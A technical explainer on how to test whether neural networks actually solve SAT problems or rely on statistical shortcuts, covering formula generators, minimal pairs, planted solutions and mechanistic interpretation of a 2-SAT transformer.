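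3-SAT leaves less room for this, because the work needed near the threshold grows so quickly with formula size. Beyond some size, nearly every formula near the threshold will need more steps than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. If the mechanism found for connectivity also operates in 3-SAT, which none of these studies tested, training on such formulas should produce a network that guesses well from statistics, much like those that scored about 80 per cent at 600 variables.

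## How test formulas are varied and what each result shows

Predictions based on simple statistics give a baseline accuracy. To find out what a network does beyond using those statistics, experimenters train it on one kind of formula, test it on others, and compare its pattern of errors with those of known methods.

### The procedure

An experimenter first picks a training region (a range of densities and sizes, and a rule for drawing clauses), then several test regions that each differ from it in one respect. Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas should be equally common at every density and size, not just overall. In the collection built by Hazra and colleagues, which covers 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11, the unsatisfiable formulas typically have more clauses, so balancing only the overall totals would still let a network use the number of clauses to guess the label.

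After training, the scores go into a table with a row for each training region and a column for each test region. If every row is low in the same column, those formulas are probably hard for the architecture regardless of its training. If only one row is low in that column, the network trained on that region learned something that does not carry over to those formulas. This happened with SimpleLogic, where a network trained on labels-first problems failed on rules-first problems that another network with the same architecture had learned to solve.

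The last step is to run reference methods on the same formulas, including the density-only guesser, a classifier using a few statistics, and a solver with a limit on its steps. A network with hand-set weights is also useful because it shows whether the architecture can solve the problem.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues did nearly all of this in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024). They trained small language models to write out a search before answering, using three kinds of 3-SAT formula: pairs that differ in one literal, ordinary random formulas, and formulas that favor some variables and signs. All had densities between 4.1 and 4.4, with balanced labels. Each model scored above 99 per cent on all three kinds when the number of variables stayed within the training range, but accuracy fell sharply with more variables. A transformer whose weights they compiled from a program solved every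 test set, up to 20 variables.

The number of formulas in each cell limits how precisely the table can measure accuracy. At an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 formulas and 6 percentage points with 70.

### Density, size and clause length

Varying the density α at a fixed number of variables is the simplest test, but on its own it is one of the weakest. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) notes that density and the amount of search needed change together near the threshold, so a model that uses density as a cue can show the familiar dip in performance without doing any search. Using equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each density removes this problem.

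Some edits change a formula's density α without changing whether it is satisfiable. Any clause C can be replaced by two longer ones, C ∨ x and C ∨ ¬x, which are both true exactly when C is true. Doing this to every clause doubles α. Adding new variables in a few easily satisfied clauses lowers α. If a network's prediction changes after such an edit, the network is relying on something other than satisfiability, but that could be the formula's length, which the edit also changes, rather than its density. These edits are a suggestion and do not come from a published test.

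Varying the size of the formulas tests whether a method works on sizes it was not trained on. The density should match the crossover point for each size, because otherwise the share of satisfiable formulas would change along with the size.

Larger formulas also have longer inputs and may contain variable names the network has never seen. Pan and colleagues dealt with the names by shuffling them during training, so that a model trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables still saw all 20 names. Length is harder to separate from size. One control, which is also only a proposal, would be to pad a 10-variable formula with an easy satisfiable block on other variables until it is as long as a 20-variable one. If accuracy fell as much on the padded formula as on the larger one, length would be the more likely cause.

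Longer clauses raise the threshold. At α = 7, large random 3-SAT formulas are almost all unsatisfiable and 4-SAT formulas almost all satisfiable, so a density rule learned on 3-SAT gets nearly all of these 4-SAT formulas wrong. This test only works if the network accepts both clause lengths. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), for example, nothing in the model depends on clause length or on the number of variables or clauses, so the same trained weights run on formulas of any size or clause length.

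### Signs, names and order

A generator with skewed polarity makes one sign more common than the other. If it negates each literal with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the assignment that makes every variable true violates an average of 2.7 per cent of 3-SAT clauses, down from 12.5 per cent. Skewed formulas therefore tend to stay satisfiable at higher densities, and their crossover has to be measured separately. Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are equally common at that crossover, so a network that uses skewed signs as evidence of satisfiability will predict "satisfiable" too often.

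Renaming variables, reordering clauses or the literals within them, and swapping a variable with its negation throughout never change whether a formula is satisfiable. A 10-variable formula has 3.6 million renamings, and the sign swaps multiply that by 1,024. A network that gives different answers to these versions is using positions or particular names. Many graph networks treat all orderings alike by design, so they pass the reordering test automatically. A network can also pass by using the main statistical cues, because density and the size of each variable's sign imbalance are the same in every version.

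### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula that differ by one small edit. The seven-clause formula from the first section has two witnesses. Adding the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d removes the first, and adding ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬d removes the second, so the resulting nine-clause formula is unsatisfiable. Changing ¬d to d in the last clause restores the second witness. The two nine-clause formulas have the same density and the same variables in every clause.

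Zhang and colleagues made their pairs by starting from unsatisfiable formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0. They tried flipping the sign of a literal, then replacing a literal with another variable, then deleting a clause, and stopped when MiniSat found the result satisfiable. Every formula yielded a pair this way. Deletion leaves a slight cue because the satisfiable formula has one fewer clause. Pan and colleagues avoided this by changing only one literal.

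A rule that misses the edit gives both formulas in a pair the same answer, so it scores 50 per cent, or zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right (Zhang and colleagues call this score ADR). Pairs are therefore a much stricter test than random formulas at the crossover, where a rule based on good statistics can score 70 or 80 per cent.

The unsatisfiable formula in a minimal pair is only just unsatisfiable, because if changing one clause makes it satisfiable, some assignment already satisfied all the other clauses. By Panchenko's theorem, a typical large random formula above the threshold is too far from satisfiable for a single edit to repair. Large minimal pairs must therefore come from near the threshold or from rare formulas elsewhere, and success on them is weak evidence of success on ordinary formulas at high density.

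### Planted solutions

To plant a solution, a generator picks an assignment and then draws only clauses that the assignment satisfies, so the formula is satisfiable at any density. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used such formulas at densities from 4.5 to 15.5 to study a graph network. A model that relied only on density would classify nearly all of them as unsatisfiable.

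This simple form of planting introduces its own cue. A 3-SAT clause has eight possible patterns of true and false literals under the planted assignment, and the generator excludes only the one in which all three are false. Each literal is true in four of the remaining seven, so a variable appears with its planted sign 57 per cent of the time. Setting each variable to match its more frequent sign recovers roughly 70 per cent of the assignment at α = 4.26 and 83 per cent at α = 15. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) states that this kind of majority vote solves formulas planted this way in linear time.

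*Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, by Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, removed the sign cue by planting an assignment together with its opposite. This also excludes clauses whose three literals are all true under the planted assignment, and the remaining six patterns make each literal true half the time. At densities of 20 to 60, the clause-learning solver zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times as many branches with two planted solutions as with one. With 10,000 variables, WalkSAT took as long on doubly planted formulas as on ordinary random ones below the threshold. It was much faster when started from an assignment that agreed with one of the solutions on 75 per cent of the variables, which is about what a majority vote gives for a single planted solution.

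Pairs of literals can still give a doubly planted formula away. The table compares the generators under the planted assignment.

| Clauses allowed | Literals that are true | Pairs of literals with the same truth value |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary random formula) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one true literal | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| At least one true and one false | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| An odd number true | 1/2 | 1/2 |

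The last generator matches random formulas on both counts, so it is an example of quiet planting. Ahmadi and colleagues prove limits on how well algorithms that rely on averages over clauses can distinguish quietly planted formulas from random ones, and they extend the method to several planted solutions. Gaussian elimination can solve their formulas, which is a different weakness, but they note that adding a little noise prevents this.

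Planted formulas are safer for testing than for training. They are all satisfiable, so the unsatisfiable examples must come from another generator, and a network trained on both may learn to tell the generators apart. With simple planting, counting how often each variable appears with and without negation would be enough to distinguish them.

### Asking for a witness

A yes-or-no answer is right half the time by luck, but a random assignment to a 20-variable formula with 85 clauses satisfies it only about once in 85,000 tries. Setting each variable to its more frequent sign improves the odds to very roughly one in 200, if clauses fail independently. The task is much easier at low density, where a random assignment satisfies a 10-clause formula about a quarter of the time. A satisfying assignment is therefore strong evidence that the network solved the formula only when the formula has enough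 clauses.

A formula should count as solved only if every clause holds. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) instead reports the share of clauses that a graph network trained on easy 3-SAT satisfies on medium and hard formulas. This share is well above that of random assignments and rises with more training data. But a random assignment satisfies 87.5 per cent of 3-SAT clauses on average, so an assignment that satisfies a high share can still be far from a solution.

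Asking a network for a witness (a satisfying assignment) tests it only on satisfiable formulas, because unsatisfiable formulas have no witness. A network that finds witnesses reliably may only be doing local search.

### Mixtures of two- and three-literal clauses

Formulas that mix 2-SAT and 3-SAT clauses can show whether a network has learned only the easier problem's method. In *2+p-SAT*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues study random formulas in which a share p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two. Up to p of about 0.41, the threshold is at α = 1/(1 − p) clauses per variable, where the two-literal clauses alone reach one per variable. With 100 variables and p = 0.3, that means 100 two-literal clauses and 43 three-literal ones. For large formulas with these proportions, the three-literal clauses do not affect where the threshold lies. *Some Results on Random Mixed SAT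 Problems* (2023) gives the conjectured limit for this as 0.703 three-literal clauses per variable.

Beyond that limit, a large share of the variables freezes all at once as the density crosses the threshold. *Phase coexistence and finite-size scaling in random combinatorial problems* reports that the formulas become hard for search algorithms only beyond this limit, although the worst cases are NP-complete for any p above zero. *Phase Transitions and all that* describes the same change for a DPLL algorithm, whose running time goes from polynomial to exponential.

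A network that has learned only to follow implications through two-literal clauses would be nearly always right on large formulas away from the threshold, as long as p, the fraction of three-literal clauses, stays below 0.4. At higher p, it would start to call formulas satisfiable when the three-literal clauses make them unsatisfiable. A DPLL procedure with too few steps would also do worse there, so the clearest comparison uses formulas small enough for full search. At 15 or 20 variables the change will be gradual, and the expected curve should be computed with solvers. The experiment would be easy to run because Richardson and Sabharwal's generator already has a setting for the mix of two- and three-literal clauses.

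### Parity constraints

In XORSAT, each constraint fixes whether an odd or an even number of its variables are true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, the constraint a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1 requires an odd number. As a 3-SAT formula it becomes

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c).

Each variable occurs twice with each sign, so sign counts carry no information. Here is a system of four such equations:

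- a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1
- a ⊕ d ⊕ e = 1
- b ⊕ d ⊕ f = 1
- c ⊕ e ⊕ f = 1

Every variable appears in exactly two equations, so adding all four cancels the left-hand sides. The right-hand sides add up to 4, which is even, and the system is satisfiable. Changing any one of them to 0 makes it unsatisfiable, although any three of the equations can still hold together. The two versions have the same number of clauses and the same sign counts, and no check that looks at fewer than all four equations can tell them apart. (Tseitin formulas, which come up in the section on solver hardness, are built from parity constraints in the same way.)

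Gaussian elimination does this adding and cancelling systematically. *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) explains that it finds whether the equations have a solution, what the solutions are and how many there are, all in polynomial time. Local search does badly because flipping a variable changes the status of every equation that contains it. If a variable is in six equations and only one of them is unsatisfied, flipping it repairs that one and breaks the other five. In ordinary SAT, many clauses have a second true literal, so they stay satisfied after the flip.

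Random XORSAT is also hard for algorithms other than local search. *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods* notes that some algorithms that need exponential time on random SAT also perform badly on random XORSAT, and *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas* uses random 3-XORSAT as a hard comparison set for both WalkSAT and DPLL-type solvers. A network that kept solving XORSAT formulas as they grew would have to be doing something like Gaussian elimination. Failure would show only that the network had not learned elimination, which is expected after training on random 3-SAT.

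### The profile each method predicts

The table gives the scores that five methods should get on ordinary random 3-SAT formulas, deduced from how the methods work rather than measured. Enumeration and DPLL guess at random when they run out of steps, and the two methods that cannot prove unsatisfiability answer "unsatisfiable" when they find no satisfying assignment.

| Method | Across α, with n fixed | At the crossover, as n grows |
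|---|---|---|
| Density-only guesser | Near 100% far from the crossover, 50% at it | Stays at 50% |
| Unit propagation without backtracking | High at low α, very low from about 2.7 to just below the crossover, high above it | Falls to 50% |
| Full enumeration with a step limit | 100% at every α while 2^n is within the limit | 100%, then a fall within a few variables |
| DPLL with a step limit | High at both ends, with a dip around the crossover once n is large enough | 100%, then a gradual fall towards 50% |
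| Local search with a step limit | High at low α, a dip below the crossover, high above it | Near 100%, then a fall towards 50% |

Unit propagation has the most distinctive profile because its worst scores come well before the crossover. The version analyzed in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* sets a random literal to true, propagates, and repeats without backtracking. On large formulas, it has some chance of finding a satisfying assignment below α = 8/3 and almost none above. Between 8/3 and the satisfiability threshold, nearly all formulas are satisfiable, but the method calls nearly all of them unsatisfiable.

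The density at which local search begins to fail depends on the version of the algorithm and the number of steps it is allowed. Kramer, Boes and Eisert (2026), in *Using deep learning to construct stochastic local search SAT solvers*, tested a simple WalkSAT that flips a random variable from an unsatisfied clause. With 100 to 300 variables and a million steps, it worked up to a density of about 2.9. Achlioptas and colleagues used a version that chooses greedily half the time. With 10,000 variables and 100 million flips, it worked up to about 4.2.

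### Why a dip is not evidence of a shortcut

The density-only guesser and the step-limited DPLL solver both do worst near the crossover. The guesser fails there because density no longer predicts the answer, and the solver fails because its search takes too long. With a 50-millisecond limit, K-Dense's plain DPLL solver would finish most formulas near the crossover at 50 variables but fewer than half at 100, even though the algorithm is correct at both sizes.

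The scores can even coincide. Suppose a correct algorithm finishes a share f of the formulas and gives the more common answer for the rest. If p is the share of satisfiable formulas, among the unfinished ones as well as overall, its accuracy is

f + (1 − f) × max(p, 1 − p).

At the crossover, with f = 0.4, this is 70 per cent, about what the small decision trees of Xu and colleagues achieve without search.

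Evaluations should therefore count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. Pan and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, and note that this can push accuracy well below 50 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 formulas with 50 variables, about four in five runs never finished. A low completion rate suggests that the model had too few steps, although a model can also run out of time without making progress.

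High, flat accuracy on small formulas is equally ambiguous. With 10 variables, enumeration takes little compute and gives the same perfect accuracy profile as DPLL. A network could also have learned a computation that works for every 10-variable formula but doesn't extend to 11. The small formulas in these experiments also need very little search. Richardson and Sabharwal ran the solver Z3 on their food-rules formulas and found a median of 4 conflicts for those with 5 to 12 variables, and 13 for those with 20 to 50.

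Pan and colleagues' results fit this description. They conclude that their models very likely learned a reasoning procedure that works at the sizes used in training, but not for formulas of arbitrary length. The transfer between kinds of formula supports the claim that the models learned such a procedure, especially since one kind consisted of minimal pairs. The failure at larger sizes supports the claim that the procedure is limited by length, but it does not show that the models used a shortcut at the smaller sizes.

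### Which combinations separate the cases

To distinguish a shortcut from an algorithm with too few steps, we need formulas that the algorithm can solve in few steps but on which the cue gives the wrong answer. Minimal pairs with 8 or 10 variables meet both conditions. So does the low-density formula from the first section that hides an eight-clause contradiction among hundreds of harmless clauses, at least for a solver that branches on the right variables early. If a network fails on such formulas, the amount of search needed can't explain the failure, provided that the network can handle their length. If it succeeds on them and fails only near the crossover at larger sizes, a shortage of steps becomes the better explanation.

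Changing the number of steps while keeping the formulas the same tests that explanation. A graph network can run for more rounds, and a language model can write a longer chain of thought. With more steps, a search procedure should solve more formulas, starting with those that needed only slightly more steps than it had before, while a guesser that uses only density gains nothing. A lack of improvement does not rule out search, because a network may fail to use more rounds than it had in training.

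Large, dense formulas can distinguish enumeration from DPLL. At α = 10 and 100 variables, DPLL would search a tree of at most 128 branches, by the rough calculation in the first section, while enumeration would have about 10^30 assignments to check. To distinguish DPLL from local search, an experimenter can mix doubly planted formulas near the threshold with unsatisfiable ones of the same density. Local search gives the same answer for both kinds if it runs out of steps. DPLL can tell them apart if the formulas are small enough for it to finish, but at those sizes the difference shows only if local search has a tight step limit.

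Even a full set of scores cannot show which program a network has learned. With generous limits, DPLL, clause learning and any other correct method give the same verdicts on every formula they finish. Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

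## A transformer trained on 2-SAT: the algorithm read from its weights and how to test that reading

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to classify 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It classified 99.76 per cent of its test formulas correctly. They then worked out an interpretation, a human-readable program meant to describe what the network computes, and measured how closely the network follows it.

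Palumbo and colleagues describe the algorithm they found as a simple parser followed by an approximate brute-force evaluation. Five variables have only 32 assignments, so trying them all takes little computation. The network does not seem to use the fast method for 2-SAT, which follows arrows through the implication graph.

### How two layers can try 32 assignments

Each layer has an attention step, which lets positions share information, and a set of hidden neurons, which process what arrives. In this network, the first layer parses the formula, turning a string of symbols into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 hidden neurons matter for the answer, and each responds to formulas satisfied by particular assignments. The output acts as an OR, giving "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

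It may seem odd that one layer of neurons can test a whole assignment, but a version built by hand shows that it takes very little. With five variables there are ten pairs of variables and four ways to sign each pair, so there are 40 possible clauses. Any one assignment violates exactly ten of them, one for each pair. Suppose the attention step averages over the clauses in the formula, so that a neuron receives the share of the formula taken up by each of the 40. The neuron can add up the shares of the ten clauses that its assignment violates. Call this sum f. In a ten-clause formula with v violated clauses, f = v/10, and a neuron that computes

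max(0, 1 − 10f) = max(0, 1 − v)

is active if v is 0 and silent otherwise. Thirty-two such neurons and an OR decide every ten-clause formula on five variables. The trained network need not use these exact weights, but its architecture has room for the method.

Take this formula:

(¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬d ∨ e) ∧ (¬e ∨ a) ∧ (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d) ∧ (c ∨ e) ∧ (a ∨ ¬d).

The first five clauses form a loop of implications that makes all five variables equal, and the sixth rules out making them all false. The last four clauses follow from the first six. The only satisfying assignment therefore makes every variable true. In the hand-built version, the neuron for this assignment is active because no clause is violated, while the other 31 are inactive. If the last clause becomes ¬a ∨ ¬d, the all-true assignment violates that clause, its neuron becomes inactive too, and the output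 correctly changes to "unsatisfiable".

The example also shows where a trained network is likely to struggle. A neuron has to distinguish assignments that violate no clauses from those that violate exactly one, which are common. For ten random clauses on five variables, an average of 1.8 assignments violate none and 6.0 violate exactly one. A neuron whose threshold is slightly off will misclassify assignments that violate one clause long before it misclassifies those that violate four.

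### Four axioms for an interpretation

A plausible explanation of what neurons do still needs to be tested. To test theirs, Palumbo and colleagues borrow from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that studies how a simplified program can track a complicated one. They divide the network and the proposed program into matching steps, then check whether one can replace the other at each step.

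For an input x, let zᵢ be the network's internal state after step i and yᵢ the program's state. The function hᵢ is the program's step i. An abstraction function Aᵢ translates network states into program states, for instance by turning a vector of activations into a list of clauses, and a concretization function Cᵢ translates program states back into network states. Rᵢ runs the rest of the network from a given state after step i and returns its answer, and t(x) is the answer of the unmodified network.

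| Axiom | What should agree | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program, run from the start, and the network's translated state | yᵢ = Aᵢ(zᵢ) |
| Component equivalence | One program step, started from the network's real state, and the network's next state | hᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)) = Aᵢ(zᵢ) |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer before and after the program replaces all steps up to i | Rᵢ(Cᵢ(yᵢ)) = t(x) |
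| Component replaceability | The network's answer before and after the program replaces step i alone | Rᵢ(Cᵢ(hᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)))) = t(x) |

No real network meets these conditions on every input. Each axiom therefore allows its condition to fail with probability at most ε, the error rate, when the input x is drawn from a distribution D.

In the 2-SAT case, the program lists the clauses, then works out which of the 34 neurons should be on, then takes an OR. For the formula above, prefix equivalence after the second step requires the network to turn on exactly the neurons that the program turns on when the all-true assignment is the only witness. To test prefix replaceability after the first step, the experimenter replaces the first block's output with an encoding of the ten clauses and checks whether the network still answers "satisfiable".

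If every step of the program matches the network on a formula, the whole run matches too, because each step starts from a correct state. The error rate for prefix equivalence is therefore at most the sum of the error rates for component equivalence. The replaceability axioms test whether a quantity the program tracks affects the answer, by replacing that quantity. Matching states cannot show this, because a quantity can be present in the network without the rest of the network using it.

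### Two accounts of the same neurons

Replacing the first block with the parser changes the network's answer on 4.2 per cent of formulas (ε = 0.042). Since the intact network is wrong on 0.24 per cent, the altered one is between 95.6 and 96.0 per cent accurate. The parser is therefore a good description of the block, but the replacement loses some information. The later layers may use details of the block's output that a list of clauses leaves out, or the translation back into activations may be too coarse.

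Palumbo and colleagues compare two accounts of the 34 neurons. The fuller one describes each neuron as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about which assignments satisfy the formula. The simpler one describes each neuron as just an OR, which is on if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula.

| | Fuller account | Simpler account |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the hidden neurons | 0.182 | 0.309 |
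| Error in the output computed from those predictions | 0.0128 | 0.0029 |

The simpler account predicts the neurons less accurately but the answer more accurately. This is possible because the answer is an OR of the neurons, so most mistakes on individual neurons don't change it. If a satisfiable formula turns on six neurons and an account predicts only five of them, its predicted state is wrong but its answer is right. Under the equivalence axioms as written, one wrong neuron out of 34 makes the whole state wrong. An error rate of 0.182 could therefore mean that a typical neuron is mispredicted about once in 190 formulas, if mistakes on different neurons never coincide, or far more often if they do.

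The simpler account may match the network's outputs so well because it is a nearly perfect 2-SAT solver, which would disagree with the network mainly where the network is wrong. This would explain why its rate of disagreement with the network, 0.29 per cent, is almost the same as the network's own error rate, 0.24 per cent. If both rates come from the same distribution, the simpler account gets between 0.05 and 0.53 per cent of formulas wrong. The fuller account must get at least 1.04 per cent wrong, which makes it a worse solver than the network.

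Decision trees can capture a real neuron's quirks, such as staying off when one assignment satisfies the formula but another does not. As a result, some satisfiable formulas may turn on no neuron. For an unsatisfiable formula, the answer to every question in the tree is "no", so the trees treat all such formulas the same way, and these formulas are unlikely to cause the errors. If half the formulas are satisfiable, the fuller account probably misses at least one satisfiable formula in fifty. The actual network avoids most of these misses, presumably because its neurons have graded activations, and several weak activations can add up to a "satisfiable" output where on-or-off neurons would all stay off.

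Output agreement is also very weak evidence when a network is this accurate. A textbook 2-SAT solver based on the implication graph would disagree with the network on exactly 0.24 per cent of formulas, which is less often than either account does, even though the solver's algorithm is unrelated to the 34 neurons that test assignments. The case for brute-force evaluation rests on the internal comparisons, where the better account still has an error rate of 0.182. That is a good reason to treat the account as only approximate.

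### Whether the detectors cover every formula

Sampling can miss a rare satisfiable formula that turns on none of the predicted neurons. A solver can check the program, as opposed to the network, for such formulas without sampling. Forty yes-or-no variables, one for each possible clause, represent a formula, and the solver searches for a satisfiable set of at most ten clauses that turns on no detector. If it proves that no such set exists, every satisfiable formula of this size turns on at least one detector. There are about 850 million ways to choose ten different clauses out of 40, so checking every formula by enumeration is also possible.

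Under the simpler account, the program is right on every five-variable formula if and only if each of the 32 assignments is on at least one of the 34 neurons' lists. The example formula shows that six clauses can leave a single witness on five variables, and changing signs turns any assignment into that witness. So if an assignment is missing from every list, the program misses a satisfiable formula that has only that witness. The length of a neuron's list does not matter, and 34 being close to 32 does not mean that each neuron has an assignment to itself.

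The fuller account needs the solver because its trees can combine questions. Suppose only one neuron responds to assignment s, and it does so only when another assignment, s′, fails to satisfy the formula. If both assignments satisfy a formula, it could then activate no neuron, even though both appear in the trees.

Full coverage would prove that the program is correct, but not that the network runs it. The evidence for that is still the measured ε, which depends on the formulas the experimenter sampled.

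### Every error rate belongs to a distribution

An average error rate can hide total failure on a rare kind of formula. The output error of 0.0029 is compatible with an account that is wrong on every formula in a family making up 0.25% of the test set. On a new test set containing only that family, the same network and program would have an error rate of 1.

A simple bound shows how far the measured rates can travel. Let P(x) be the probability of formula x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the new one. Suppose that no formula is more than w times as likely under Q as under P, so that Q(x) ≤ wP(x) for every x. Let E be the set of formulas on which the axiom's condition fails. Then

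Q(E) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ wP(x) = wP(E) ≤ wε,

where both sums run over the formulas in E. The new error rate is at most w times the old one.

This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the errors, because Q might concentrate on exactly the formulas in E. It becomes uninformative once w reaches 1/ε, which is 345 for the simpler account's output, 78 for the fuller account's output, 24 for the first block, and 5.5 or 3.2 for the neurons, depending on the account. If a formula has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q, no finite w exists and the bound doesn't apply. These error rates therefore don't cover formulas with a sixth variable or an eleventh clause.

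For example, suppose every formula uses five variables and has ten clauses drawn independently from the 40 possible ones. Some formulas will therefore repeat a clause. If a new test set contains only formulas with a given number of different clauses, its w is one divided by the share of such formulas in the original distribution.

| Different clauses | Share of original formulas | w | Bound: output, simpler account | Bound: first block | Bound: neurons, fuller account |
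|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 43% | 2.3 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 22% | 4.5 | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 5.3% | 19 | 0.055 | 0.80 | none |
| 6 | 0.60% | 166 | 0.48 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,123 | none | none | none |

The bottom row is the interesting one for a study of thresholds. Five different clauses on five variables make one clause per variable, the density of the 2-SAT threshold, and none of the measured rates constrains what happens there. Every such formula could break the account and contribute only 0.0003 to the average. (A generator that never repeats a clause would put all its formulas in the top row and give no bound for the others.)

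The bound is a worst case. An experimenter who keeps the result for each test formula can get a better estimate by recomputing the error rate on the formulas that resemble the new distribution. But only about 32 of 100,000 test formulas would have five different clauses, so it is easier to generate new ones.

### What brute-force evaluation predicts

The network's training distribution is narrow. With ten clauses and at most five variables, each formula has a clause density α of at least 2, twice the threshold for large 2-SAT formulas. Many are still satisfiable because they are so small. Formulas with five variables have an average of 2⁵ × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 1.8, witnesses. If half of these formulas are satisfiable, those have about 3.6 witnesses on average.

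The interpretation is more credible if it correctly predicts the model's behavior in cases it was not derived from. It predicts that accuracy should stay flat as density changes, as with any full enumeration within its step limit, and should depend more on the number of satisfying assignments, or witnesses. If a neuron sometimes fails to respond to a satisfying assignment, the answer for a formula with one witness depends on a few neurons, while a formula with seven gives the model several chances to answer correctly. Errors on satisfiable formulas should therefore be concentrated among those with a single witness, and errors on unsatisfiable formulas among those with several assignments that nearly satisfy them.

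An experimenter who keeps ten clauses can raise the density α by using fewer variables, to 2.5 with four, 3.3 with three and 5 with two. Lowering α would need a sixth variable, for which the network has no trained symbol. But the experimenter can still loosen the formula by making some clauses redundant, either by repeating clauses or by including ones that the others already imply, as the last four do in the example formula. Repeating clauses so that only five are different raises the average number of witnesses to 6.9, compared with 1.1 when all ten are different. The two methods have the same logical effect but give the network different inputs, so if it does badly with only one of them, the cause is probably the form of the input.

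Density and the number of witnesses normally change together, but an experimenter can separate them here by varying the number of clauses in formulas that have exactly one witness. On five variables, such a formula needs at least six different clauses, so the experimenter can build sets with six, seven, eight, nine and ten. Each formula gets an unsatisfiable partner, made by changing one redundant clause so that the witness violates it. If the model uses brute-force evaluation, its accuracy should be roughly equal on all five sets.

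Varying the length of the implication chains helps distinguish brute force from the textbook method. In the example formula, the shortest chain from ¬a to a has three arrows. Replacing the last four clauses with repeats of clauses from the first six lengthens the shortest chain to five arrows without changing the witness. A network that followed arrows might get worse as the chains got longer, but we wouldn't expect this of a network that tried assignments.

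| Change | Trying assignments | Following implications |
|---|---|---|
| More different clauses, one witness throughout | No effect | Depends on the chains |
| More witnesses | Fewer satisfiable formulas missed | No direct effect |
| Longer chains, same witnesses | No effect | More errors once chains exceed the network's reach |
| Four variables in place of five | No effect | No effect, or fewer errors |
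| A network trained afresh on six variables | About twice as many assignments to cover | Two more literals to connect |

The test in the last row requires a new network, but it may be the most informative. Brute force must check 64 assignments with six variables and 1,024 with ten. If the number of neurons that matter grows in proportion, that would strongly support the account. If a ten-variable network needs only 60 such neurons, each on-or-off in the way the account describes, it is probably using a method other than brute force at that size.

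If this reading is correct, the network should start to label unsatisfiable formulas "satisfiable" as formulas get longer. In the hand-built version, the neuron's threshold assumes ten clauses. With 20 clauses, one violation makes up only a twentieth of the average, so the neuron computes 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 instead of 0 and stays on when it should be off. A trained network would also face positions it never saw in training, which could spoil this test. Using a network trained on formulas of varying length would make the test cleaner.

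These tests are a proposal, and no published study seems to have run them on the 2-SAT network. The experimenter should record the activations of the 34 neurons along with the network's answers, since the network and its interpretation can fail separately. If accuracy holds up but the neurons stop matching the program, the interpretation only described how the network handles the training formulas. If the network starts to make mistakes and the program predicts which ones, that is better evidence for the interpretation than any further agreement on easy formulas.

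### Interpretations that stop fitting

There is precedent for the first of these outcomes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on controlled tasks such as balanced brackets, then simplified the networks' internal representations with standard tools such as clustering and dimensionality reduction. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on data like the training data, but less closely on data with a new structure. In some cases the original network handled the new structure and the simplified version did not, so a researcher who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

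Similar problems occur in language models, where researchers usually read features from a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the model's internal state as a short list of active features, each labeled in words. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether these lists stay the same when the wording changes, using five families of open models. It compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists.

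With GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing a single word with a synonym could lower the index to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 shared features for two lists of 20. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.13, or between four and five shared features. Transcoders, which imitate one computation inside the model, were more stable in GPT-2, with an index of 0.79 after the synonym change and 0.54 after the rephrasing. In Gemma 2, the sparse autoencoder was more stable than the transcoder.

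These rewordings are deliberately unfavourable, and a changed feature list doesn't always mean the stand-in is wrong. Ladner and Althoff point out that the model itself may respond differently to a paraphrase, and GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes. An interpretation that stayed the same while the model changed would be wrong. The stand-in should therefore be judged by the gap between it and the model, which they found generally grows in GPT-2's later layers.

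Their remedy is to guarantee a maximum error instead of an average one. They enclose all the synonym variants of a sentence in a continuous region, and a verifier computes a limit on how far the stand-in can depart from the model anywhere inside it. Unlike the bound wε, this limit covers inputs that nobody has sampled. When they trained the GPT-2 autoencoder to keep the limit low, it fell by about 90 per cent at the layer they tested. Even then, they could prove survival under every variant for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. The verifier also works on only one layer at a time, because current methods don't scale to the full model.

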